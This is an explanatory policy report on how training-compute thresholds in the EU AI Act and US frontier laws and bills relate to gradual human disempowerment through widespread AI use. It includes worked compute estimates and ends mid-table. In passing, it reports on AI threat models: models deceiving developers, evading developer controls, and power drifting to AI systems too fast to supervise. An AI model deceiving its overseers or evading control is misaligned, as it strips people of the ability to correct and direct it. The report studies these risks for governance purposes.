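# Training-compute thresholds and the gradual loss of human influence through widespread AI use

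## Training compute, running compute and the argument in outline

A training-compute threshold is a legal rule that applies to artificial intelligence (AI) models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers have extra duties for general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human work and judgement, without a sudden takeover. One argument is that if people lose influence through many ordinary AI systems, adopted everywhere for ordinary reasons, then a rule that applies only to exceptionally large training runs will miss the loss. Whether this argument is right depends on several separate claims and a little arithmetic.

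### Models, training and running

An AI model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a structure called the architecture (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses its parameters to predict the next token. The developer sets the parameters through training rather than by hand. During training, the model processes enormous quantities of text, and whenever a prediction is inaccurate, the training program adjusts the parameters to make similar predictions slightly better.

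The *International AI Safety Report 2026* splits training into two stages. Pre-training gives the model its general knowledge, and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then fits the model to a purpose, for example by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. People can then run the trained model, which answers their requests one token at a time. This is called inference.

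A model is also different from the system around it. The same report gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. Training-compute thresholds apply to models, but an employer or a ministry adopts a system.

### Counting the operations

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step, such as one addition or one multiplication. Total computation is counted in FLOP, while speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. Nvidia's A100 chip can perform up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week by Heim and Koessler's calculation. At that speed, one chip would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP. In practice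 it would need two or three times as long, because large training runs typically achieve only 30 to 50 per cent of their chips' peak speed, according to *Estimation*, the research group Epoch AI's guide to how it compiles its database of models.

For language models there is a shortcut that needs no knowledge of the chips. Let N be the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model trains on, counting a token again each time the training program reuses it. Two approximations, which go back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, are now standard:

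- Training compute ≈ 6 × N × D
- Running compute ≈ 2 × N for each token

Passing a token forward through the model takes 2N operations because each of the N parameters takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Training needs this forward pass and then a backward pass, in which the program works out how changing each parameter would change the error. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation, or 4N operations per token. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, explains that this is because the program has to do the calculation once for the parameters and again for the inputs to each layer. Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for D tokens.

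Both formulas omit most of the compute used by attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the others in a text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, put this at typically under 10 per cent of the total for the models it covered, though the share grows with the length of text a model handles at once. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, N should count only those active parameters. Reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training, takes more compute per token. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass (2N) to generate each token of a practice answer, another to run it through a reference model, and the usual 6N to learn from it, for a total of about 10N.

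In an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission accepts any method of estimating compute that is accurate to within 30 per cent, and gives the same 6ND formula for language models of the standard type.

Now take a model with 100 billion parameters and 16.7 trillion training tokens:

6 × 10^11 × 1.67 × 10^13 ≈ 10^25 FLOP

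That is almost exactly the EU's threshold. Running the same model takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP, which one A100 at full speed can perform in less than a second. The training run used as much compute as 50 billion such answers.

Running compute keeps accumulating with use after the training total is fixed. Dividing the training compute, 6ND, by the running compute per token, 2N, gives 3D, so total running compute overtakes training compute once a model of any size has processed three tokens in use for every token it trained on. Here that means 50 trillion tokens, or 50 billion answers, which a service giving 100 million answers a day would reach in about 500 days. Models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer pass the mark sooner, because each intermediate step adds more tokens at 2N each. For systems in use at scale,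 *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* puts the eventual running total at up to several orders of magnitude above the training total.

### Thresholds and gradual disempowerment

The rationale for using training compute in law is that models trained with more compute tend to make fewer prediction errors, models that make fewer errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to be able to do more harm through misuse or malfunction. Heim and Koessler, who favour thresholds, grant that each of these links is imperfect and call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They want the threshold to serve as an easy initial filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. The concern about gradual disempowerment is different. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably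 well largely because they needed people's labour and thought, and that this need shrinks as AI becomes the more competitive choice. On their account, this can happen without any model seeking power or making a sudden leap in ability.

The phrase "systemic risk" has two meanings in this debate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it for risks that result from widespread deployment across society and the economy, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues have in mind. The EU AI Act uses it for large-scale risks connected with the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. A law against systemic risk in the EU's sense may therefore have little to do with the risks of widespread deployment.

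### Model A and Model B

A hypothetical Model A took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train and serves a few hundred researchers. Its size is large but realistic, since Epoch AI lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run. Model B, also hypothetical, took 5 × 10^24 FLOP, about what the 100-billion-parameter model above would have needed with half as much text. Thousands of organisations use Model B to screen job applicants, draft official letters and set prices.

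| | Training compute | Use | A line at 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | A few hundred researchers | Catches it |
| Model B | 5 × 10^24 FLOP | Hiring, official letters and pricing in thousands of organisations | Passes it |

Model A took forty times as much compute to train as Model B, but people have handed over far more work and judgement to Model B. Model B's training compute would still be 5 × 10^24 FLOP if every organisation using it stopped tomorrow, or if ten times as many adopted it.

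Model B's developer avoids the duties triggered at 10^25 FLOP but still has others under the AI Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives 10^23 FLOP as a guide to which models count as general-purpose, and Model B is well above that. The Act also has separate rules for uses. The European Parliament's *AI Act* briefing says that the law regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Hiring is one of the uses that Heim and Koessler cite as a matter for rules on applications.

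The two models are also invented, and real models may not divide so neatly. Heim and Koessler think a model's capabilities indicate how widely people will use it and how heavily they will rely on it. If they are right, the most widely used models will tend to be those with the most training compute, and cases like Model B will be less common than the example suggests. The example shows that a model's social reach need not match its training compute, but evidence is needed to establish how often the two differ.

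### The argument

Set out as premises, the case against relying on thresholds runs like this:

1. Legal duties attach to a model because of its training compute.
2. People lose influence according to how much work and deciding passes to AI across society.
3. Systems under the line can do much of that work.
4. Rules on the largest training runs do not contain the process indirectly.
5. No other compute number tracks it either.

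Premises 1 to 4 concern today's thresholds. If all four hold, the thresholds now in law miss all or most of gradual disempowerment. The wider conclusion, that no compute threshold could track the risk, also needs premise 5, because someone could accept the first four and still propose a better threshold. A lower threshold on training compute seems a poor answer. Setting it at 10^24, for example, would cover Model B, but it would also cover a model of the same size that nobody uses. Running compute is a more serious candidate because it at least rises with use.

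One can accept all five premises and both conclusions and still want a threshold at 10^25 for the dangers it was meant to catch. Heim and Koessler themselves write that many risks come from how and where people apply a model, and that these risks call for rules on applications, where compute thresholds will usually make no sense.

The premises are different kinds of claim, and some are more secure than others. Premise 1 rests on an interpretation of statutes, and it weakens to the extent that a law can apply to a model on grounds other than its training compute.

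The argument depends mostly on premise 2, the claim about lost influence. That premise makes the relevant quantity a total for a whole society, whereas a threshold tests models one at a time. A thousand models of Model B's size would each pass the test, whatever they did together. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that attention to vivid catastrophes and identifiable incidents leads people to overlook harms that build up through daily use. Their case study concerns flattery by chatbots, manipulation and the loss of privacy, so it gives more support to the general idea that AI harms can accumulate than to any claim about human influence. "How much" is also hard to measure, because a ministry that hands its budget decisions to an AI system has presumably given up more influence than one that hands over a million routine letters, yet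 a simple tally of tasks would rank them the other way round.

The capabilities of systems under the line have to be measured, and they keep changing. Using data on more than 5,000 models, *Small models, big threats* (2026) found that the model size needed for competitive benchmark scores had fallen by up to a factor of ten in a year. But doing well on benchmarks is not the same as doing a job. The phrase "much of that work" in premise 3 also covers less than the end state that Kulveit and colleagues fear, in which machines outcompete people in almost every social function. If the last and most consequential part of that work needs frontier models, meaning the most capable of their time, then a line on training compute would catch the systems that matter most.

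A defender of thresholds could challenge premise 4 by pointing to distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The technique is common, so Model B may get much of its ability from Model A. Rules that delayed Model A or changed how it behaves could then indirectly affect Model B, even though the European Commission does not require the developer of a distilled model to count the compute used to train the larger model. Premise 4 can be true even if such effects exist, as long as they are too weak to contain the process.

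Premise 5 is the most vulnerable of the five because it rules out every quantity of compute, so one good counterexample would defeat it. The counterexample would itself have to be a quantity of compute. Heim and Koessler suggest combining training compute with the number of users to catch the most widely used models, but the number of users, not the compute, would pick out Model B.

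## Compute thresholds in law and what they trigger

Premise 1, that legal duties attach to a model because of its training compute, is roughly true of laws on frontier models but false of AI law as a whole. The EU AI Act is the hardest case for the premise because it sets a compute threshold but also lets regulators cover models below it and has separate rules for particular uses. American frontier laws are simpler and fit the premise more closely.

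The premise also leaves out what a developer must do once a model exceeds the threshold. A threshold could miss gradual disempowerment because it is too high to cover the relevant systems, or because the duties it triggers concern other dangers. In the second case, lowering the threshold would not help.

### Article 51 of the EU AI Act

Anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market is its "provider" and has basic duties under Article 53, mainly to document the model and respect copyright. Article 55 adds much heavier duties for providers of a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", who must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

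Article 51 sets out two ways for a model to enter that category, according to Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. The model can have "high-impact capabilities", which evaluators judge with benchmarks and other technical tools, or the European Commission can decide that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. The Commission can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, and it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of users as well as training compute.

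The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities. Maldonado notes in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that the provider can rebut this presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The legal ground for the duties is therefore capability, and compute is evidence of it. In practice, though, the threshold usually determines which models are covered. Above it, the presumption applies without a decision by any official, whereas a model below it will usually stay outside the category unless the Commission acts.

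Article 51(3) also lets the Commission change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. Accounts of the law published in 2026 still give the figure as 10^25, although Hacker and colleagues say it is already under scrutiny for revision.

The total includes all computation meant to raise the model's capabilities before release, so fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data count along with pre-training. Computation from users running the model later does not count. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, as a rule of thumb, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification took more than a third of the original's training compute.

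For Model B, a third is about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Suppose a ministry fine-tunes Model B, which has 100 billion parameters, on a billion tokens of its own correspondence. That takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^9, or 6 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a two-thousandth of the amount that would make the ministry a provider. Thousands of organisations could each adapt Model B to their own work this way without any of them becoming a provider.

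The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. It can also fine a company merely for refusing a request for information, wherever the company is headquartered. The Commission could also fine Model B's developer, but only for breaching the duties that apply to it, which do not include assessing systemic risk.

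### Whether a widely used but ordinary model can qualify

Suppose the Commission wanted to designate Model B because so many organisations depend on it. It would have some basis in the text, since Article 51 mentions a model's impact and Annex XIII mentions its users, but the definitions would make this difficult.

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Under Article 3(65), a risk is systemic only if it is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must also significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through the firms that build on the models.

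Much of this fits gradual disempowerment, which harms society as a whole, depends on reach, and spreads through the organisations that adopt AI. The word "specific" is harder to apply, and Hacker and colleagues think it could mean three things. Under the narrowest reading, a risk counts only if no other models pose that kind of risk. This would exclude almost everything, because older models can also assist cyberattacks and disinformation campaigns. Under the broadest, a risk counts if it comes from any capability that the most advanced models have, including one they share with ordinary models, such as writing text. Hacker and colleagues would prefer a reading this broad because it would cover discrimination and false information on a large scale. But they conclude that the law as written supports a middle reading, under which a risk counts if it is significantly greater in the most advanced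 models than in others.

On the middle reading, if Model B screens job applicants about as well as Model A does, handing hiring over to Model A is not much riskier than handing it over to Model B. The risk is then not "systemic" in the Act's sense, however large it may be in absolute terms. The definition could still cover part of gradual disempowerment. For example, if only the most advanced models can run a whole department, the risk of people losing influence in that way is greater with those models. The definition therefore excludes whatever part of gradual disempowerment ordinary models can bring about, and the size of that part depends on premise 3.

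Another difficulty is what Hacker and colleagues call a "moving target problem". When better models appear, an older one may no longer be among the most advanced and may lose its classification, even though people use it exactly as before. This suits dangers that come from new capabilities, but it is a poor fit for a slow loss of influence, because organisations can become more dependent on a model long after it has fallen behind.

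Hacker and colleagues accept that legislators may have good reasons to confine heavy duties to a few models. Doing so spares small companies, gives everyone a clear rule and directs enforcement to the most likely sources of danger. But they object that the Act builds this choice into its definition of systemic risk, which makes ordinary models appear unable to pose such risks. They would define systemic risk without reference to the frontier and then state separately which models the duties cover. That seems better. Model B might still escape the duties, but the Commission could openly treat this as a policy choice and revisit it if dependence grew.

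### The ESM3 case

The Commission's power to designate models below the compute threshold might extend to ESM3, a family of models for designing proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model predicts the rest. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue that the Commission should bring ESM3 under the systemic-risk rules because it might help someone make a biological weapon. They divide the path from intention to attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective, and other researchers doubt that current biological models add much to the danger.

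Qureshi and colleagues give ESM3's training compute as 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, about a tenth of the EU threshold. They attribute this figure to the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters and which anyone can download, but that is probably a mistake. For one pass through the 771 billion training tokens, the 6ND formula gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP for that version. It gives about 4.5 × 10^23 for the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters, and this is much closer to the published figure.

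The correction matters because the Commission uses 10^23 FLOP as a guide to which models are general-purpose. The large version is above that figure, and the small one appears to be well below it. But the small version concerns Qureshi and colleagues most, because a malicious user could run it without the safety filters that protect access to the others.

Article 51 applies only to general-purpose models, and even the large version of ESM3 may not qualify as one, whatever its training compute. Under the Commission's guidelines, a general-purpose model should be able to generate language and have been trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, but ESM3 generates proteins. The Commission reasons that models can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output gives them such a wide range of abilities. The guidelines also exclude models of physical systems. This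 approach fits poorly with Annex XIII, which lists biological sequences among the types of input and output the Commission should consider when designating a model.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Qureshi and colleagues therefore think the Commission could read "general-purpose" more broadly and then designate ESM3 under Article 51(1)(b). They also suggest revising the guidelines, amending the Act so that models that are not general-purpose can be designated, or using other instruments such as export controls. They conclude that, for now, the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3.

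Model B has the opposite problem. It easily counts as general-purpose, but it lacks ESM3's standing at the forefront of its field and its connection to weapons, a danger that the Act's recitals expressly mention. If the Commission designated ESM3, that would confirm that a model with exceptional and dangerous abilities can fall under the rules at a tenth of the threshold, but it would do little to support designating a model whose only unusual feature is how widely it is used.

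### What a provider over the line must assess

Providers with Article 55 duties, such as the provider of Model A, can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which experts drew up for the Commission in 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but providers who sign and follow it are presumed to comply with the parts of the Act it covers.

The Code names four risks that providers must assess, as Hacker and colleagues report:

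- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

The list does not include job displacement, dependence on AI or loss of civic influence. "Loss of control" concerns people's ability to direct, modify or shut down a model, and an employer has that ability over an obedient hiring system. Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that does not require any model to disobey. "Harmful manipulation" is more relevant, since mass deception could weaken citizens' influence over their government. But citizens could also lose influence without being deceived, because the state no longer needs their labour.

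A wider part of the Code requires providers to consider risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole when they look for further systemic risks. It treats compounding effects, wide reach and difficulty of reversal as signs that a risk is systemic, and all three apply to gradual disempowerment. A conscientious provider could therefore assess it, but would first have to show that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, which is again the problem with Article 3(65). Hacker and colleagues doubt that providers will use this wider part even for discrimination and false information. Those harms are much easier to demonstrate than a slow loss of influence, so few providers seem likely to assess the latter.

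It is also unclear what a provider could do about it. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) goes through the Code measure by measure. The provider develops risk scenarios, tests the model, estimates the probability and severity of harm, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the provider must reduce the risk or keep the model off the market. Some of what the Code asks for could help, such as market analysis before release, and user feedback and discussions with affected people afterwards. But the remedies are mostly measures such as filtering training data, changing the model's behaviour and restricting access. These make a model behave better, which may make employers more willing to replace a department with it.

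Each provider also sees only its own model. If ten providers each supplied a tenth of an economy's automated decisions, each could truthfully report a modest share.

Lowering the threshold to 10^24 would not fix this. Model B's developer would have to study biological weapons and cyberattacks, but not the effect of handing over so much hiring to one model. If the Code's list included loss of influence but the threshold stayed the same, providers like Model A's would study the problem and Model B's would not. Covering gradual disempowerment through this part of the Act would require both changes.

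### The rules on particular uses

A lawyer defending the Act could reply that its rules for high-risk uses apply regardless of the underlying model's training compute. The European Commission's examples of such uses include CV-sorting software, credit scoring, exam scoring and safety components in critical infrastructure. The Act has also banned certain other practices, such as social scoring and harmful manipulation, since February 2025, again regardless of compute.

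The high-risk rules require risk management, record-keeping and, most relevantly, human oversight. The people who supervise a system must be able to understand its output, disregard it and stop the system. Public authorities and some private companies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using a high-risk system. These requirements come closer to protecting human influence than anything in the rules for frontier models.

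The objection succeeds against premise 1. Employers who use Model B to screen applicants will have duties because of that use. The premise holds only if it is limited to the duties in Article 55 and their equivalents elsewhere.

However, the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that the European Parliament adopted in June 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. Rules for standalone systems, such as those used in hiring and credit, moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and rules for AI inside regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028 (Raposo 2026, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*). Raposo, who thought the original rules too demanding, considers the changes more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels has mainly given itself more time. Until December 2027, employers using Model B will be subject to data protection and discrimination law, but not yet to the Act's own rules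 on oversight in hiring.

A more lasting weakness than delay is that the rules require each system to be assessed separately for risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Ten thousand employers could each comply by using a fair and accurate screening tool, with a trained supervisor who can overrule it. If most of the tools ran on the same two or three models, and the supervisors accepted nearly every recommendation, much of the hiring in an economy would still have passed to those models. The high-risk rules don't require anyone to add up these uses.

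Hacker and colleagues discuss a related danger. If one model underlies hundreds of applications, its biases can spread through hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time. They consider this a systemic risk, though the Act may not. Their example depends on the model making mistakes, but people could lose influence even to models that make very few.

Many uses also fall outside the list. Of Model B's three uses, only hiring is clearly on it; most pricing and most drafting of official letters are not. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task or do preparatory work for a human assessment. This exemption makes sense if the concern is a wrongful decision about one person, but less so if it is influence over a whole institution, because an official who chooses from a machine's shortlist or relies on its briefing may already have given up much of the decision.

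If human oversight worked in every use the Act lists, that alone would arguably preserve people's influence over hiring, credit and education, so the quality of oversight is very important. Kyrychenko and colleagues see a conflict between rules that require human control and systems that organisations adopt because they work autonomously. A supervisor who has to check hundreds of recommendations a day can overrule them but may have little time or reason to do so. Oversight of individual decisions also does not affect how many workers a company replaces, and the Act does not limit that number.

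### Thresholds in the United States

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first compute threshold to take effect, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. It required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* says the order defined the covered models in two complementary ways. The order also set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which the largest version of ESM3 would have crossed. Legislators can therefore lower the threshold for one kind of model without lowering it for all, but they must know in advance which kind is dangerous. President Trump revoked the order when he took office.

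California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, sets its compute threshold at 10^26 and reserves its strictest rules for companies with at least $500 million in revenue. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) recorded that legislators narrowed the bill by excluding models below the threshold and removing a power that would have let the Attorney General adjust its definitions. Premise 1 describes California almost exactly, since a developer whose models all stay below 10^26 has no frontier duties and no official can designate a model on other grounds.

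Maldonado reports that New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, which could have brought in some small models derived from large ones. Amendments in March 2026 dropped this in favour of California's wording, and Illinois's SB 315 also matches California. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that the three laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* adds that the California and New York laws place duties only on developers, so an organisation that merely uses a model has none.

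These laws would not address gradual disempowerment even if they covered every model. They define catastrophic risk in terms of mass casualties or damage above a billion dollars, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws require the harm to come from a "single incident". A loss of influence spread over twenty years and thousands of organisations is neither that kind of harm nor a single incident. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill, omits the words "single incident", but it also focuses on death, serious injury and property damage.

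Maldonado defends this narrowness, arguing that frontier laws should deal with exceptional dangers and other laws with how people use AI. Colorado, Illinois and California already have rules on automated decisions that apply based on how AI is used. This division is sensible as long as one kind of law or the other covers every serious harm. But the laws on use that Maldonado mentions address discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data, which are mostly wrongs to identifiable people. Neither kind of law would cover a general loss of human influence that involved no such wrong and no catastrophe.

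Three federal bills were under discussion at the beginning of December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a common structure in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would have advanced models evaluated and the government could block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before each release. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Hashim, Irwin and Ford consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. This draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

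| Instrument | What brings a model in | What counts towards the number | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 51 and 55 | More than 10^25 FLOP (rebuttable), or a Commission decision | All compute meant to raise capabilities before release | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report incidents, secure the model |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological sequence models | Training compute | Report to the government on training, security and safety tests |
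| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Original training and later material changes | Publish safety information, report incidents |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | As in California | Similar to California |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | More than 10^26 operations | Original training and later substantial changes | Risk frameworks, independent audits, incident reports |
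| MONITOR Act (bill) | Advanced model, as the bill defines it | Depends on that definition | Obtain approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Frontier model, as the draft defines it | Depends on that definition | Meet government safety standards, allow testing before deployment |

The provision closest to this report's subject is in the SAFE AI Act, a bill that would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, require companies to keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Such a ban would protect human influence inside the companies that build frontier models. That could matter a great deal if automated research speeds up everything else, but it would not protect the influence of people in the ministries and businesses that use the models. Most of the bill's measures would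 take effect only after 18 months.

The FRONTIER Act shows that legislators can write risk categories that don't depend on casualties. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, identifies four kinds of "critical safety incident" in it, three of which require no harm. These three include unauthorised access to a model's parameters and a model deceiving its developer. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan's revised version of the bill, in November 2026, added a category of catastrophic risk from AI systems that train more powerful successors. A legislator could presumably write a category for loss of human influence as well. It would be harder to apply, because each of the existing incidents happens at a particular time and involves a particular model.

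### The dispute over a 10^25 line

In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had shown to members of Congress. The bill set the threshold for frontier models at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the figure in the state laws. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected the next day in a post that 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces. He asked whether 10^25 was still the frontier and predicted that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

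Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that leading models take about 10^27 FLOP to train, a hundred times the proposed threshold, so smaller companies would have to pay for safeguards designed for much more capable systems. He argued that large laboratories could bear this cost more easily.

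The concern about cost is reasonable, since a fixed expense burdens a small company more than a large one, and more companies will cross any fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper. Maldonado cites a projection by Epoch AI of more than 200 notable models above even 10^26 by 2030. The comparison with 10^27 is weaker, because 10^27 is twice the compute of the largest training run that Epoch AI lists, and Anthropic disclosed in December that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26. A threshold high enough to satisfy Sacks could exclude some of the world's most capable models.

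Advocates of stricter regulation criticized the same draft as too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objected that evaluators could certify themselves and that the government would have to persuade a federal court before it could stop a model. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the text did not include everything the company would like to see in law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

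Where this draft sets the threshold makes little difference to gradual disempowerment. Model B would still be below it, and the government could block a model above it only if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), that risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has broader reasons for wanting federal legislation, including widespread job losses and a loss of effective human control, according to EconoTimes. But his company's draft would not let the government block a model because of job losses, however large.

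## How widespread use of AI could reduce human influence

Frontier laws do not treat job losses as a reason to restrict a model. For the argument about disempowerment, this is a gap only if people who lose their work also lose their influence. That isn't guaranteed, because someone replaced by a machine may find another job or retire on a pension, and can still vote. The argument therefore depends on Premise 2, which is that the more of society's work and decisions AI takes over, the more influence people lose. The reasoning for this premise comes mainly from Kulveit and colleagues.

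### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why institutions provide much of what people want. People deliberately steer institutions by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on human labour and thought. An army needs soldiers who will obey, and a tax office needs a population that mostly pays voluntarily. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence protects people more than anyone notices, because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

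Both protections weaken if AI takes over the labour and the thought. A strike has little force when the company can run without the strikers, and a consumer with no wages has little spending to withhold. A security force of machines has no officers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Cultural ideas and customs could once spread only through people, so those that ruined their followers tended to disappear along with them. If AI systems write and recommend much of what circulates, a harmful ideology can keep spreading even if it ruins the people who follow it.

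People might hand over the work anyway because of competition. An employer who keeps human staff may lose business to one who doesn't, and minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes apply to human staff but not to software. States face similar pressure from rival states. When people expect machines to take over a skill, they stop learning it and firms stop teaching it, which makes the takeover harder to avoid. Companies that profit from automation can also use some of the money to lobby for more automation, much as tobacco companies spent decades influencing law and public attitudes.

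The historical claim that dependence protects people is open to doubt. Slave economies depended on enslaved people's labour but gave them almost no say. Labour seems to give people influence only when they can withhold it. People also do not always need to be useful to be protected, since states look after pensioners whose labour they do not need, partly because pensioners vote. Kulveit and colleagues would presumably reply that pensioners' votes count because soldiers, officials and taxpayers uphold the system as a whole. That reply is reasonable, but it means that replacing labour would undermine people's influence indirectly, and perhaps slowly, by weakening whatever upholds their other rights.

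### From wages to AI profits

Most governments rely heavily on taxes from their citizens, which gives them a reason to educate people, keep them productive and secure their cooperation. Historians such as Charles Tilly have argued that this reliance helped make states more responsive. If AI replaces paid work, income shifts from workers to the owners of AI, and governments get less of their revenue from workers and more from those owners.

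Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income a year, 60 in wages and 40 in profits, and the government taxes all income at 25 per cent. The split between wages and profits is close to that in the United States, where labour's share of national income has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century.

| | Wages | Profits | Tax revenue | Share of revenue from wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60 | 40 | 25 | 60% |
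| AI doubles output, wages unchanged | 60 | 140 | 50 | 30% |
| AI then replaces most paid work | 20 | 180 | 50 | 10% |

When output doubles, workers earn the same wages and pay the same tax as before, but the government gets less than a third of its money from them. Once AI has replaced most paid work, the government could lose all its tax on wages and still keep 90 per cent of its revenue.

The government could respond by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this would prevent poverty but leave citizens dependent on the government for money, while the government would no longer need theirs. The economic problem would become a political one, because people would have to trust the state when it had less reason to listen to them.

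Their main evidence is the experience of "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue. Governments that do not need to tax their people tend to face fewer demands for a say in government, and can use the money to keep the army and other powerful groups loyal. The comparison only partly supports the argument, because Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one. Institutions that are already strong may therefore survive a change in the tax base.

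A government that depended on taxes from AI profits would have good reason to please AI companies and the people who own them. At least at first, then, the tax chain would shift influence from most people to a few. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think that power may eventually pass to the AI systems, because their work will be too fast and complex for anyone to supervise. The two outcomes may feel much the same to an ordinary citizen, but they call for different remedies. Spreading the ownership of AI companies more widely would help if a few people held the power, but might do little if AI systems did.

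### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe two kinds of disempowerment for each of the three systems. In relative disempowerment, people may live well but have a shrinking share of influence. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms.

| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People grow richer through dividends or state payments, while AI systems make most economic decisions | AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and materials, and necessities become unaffordable |
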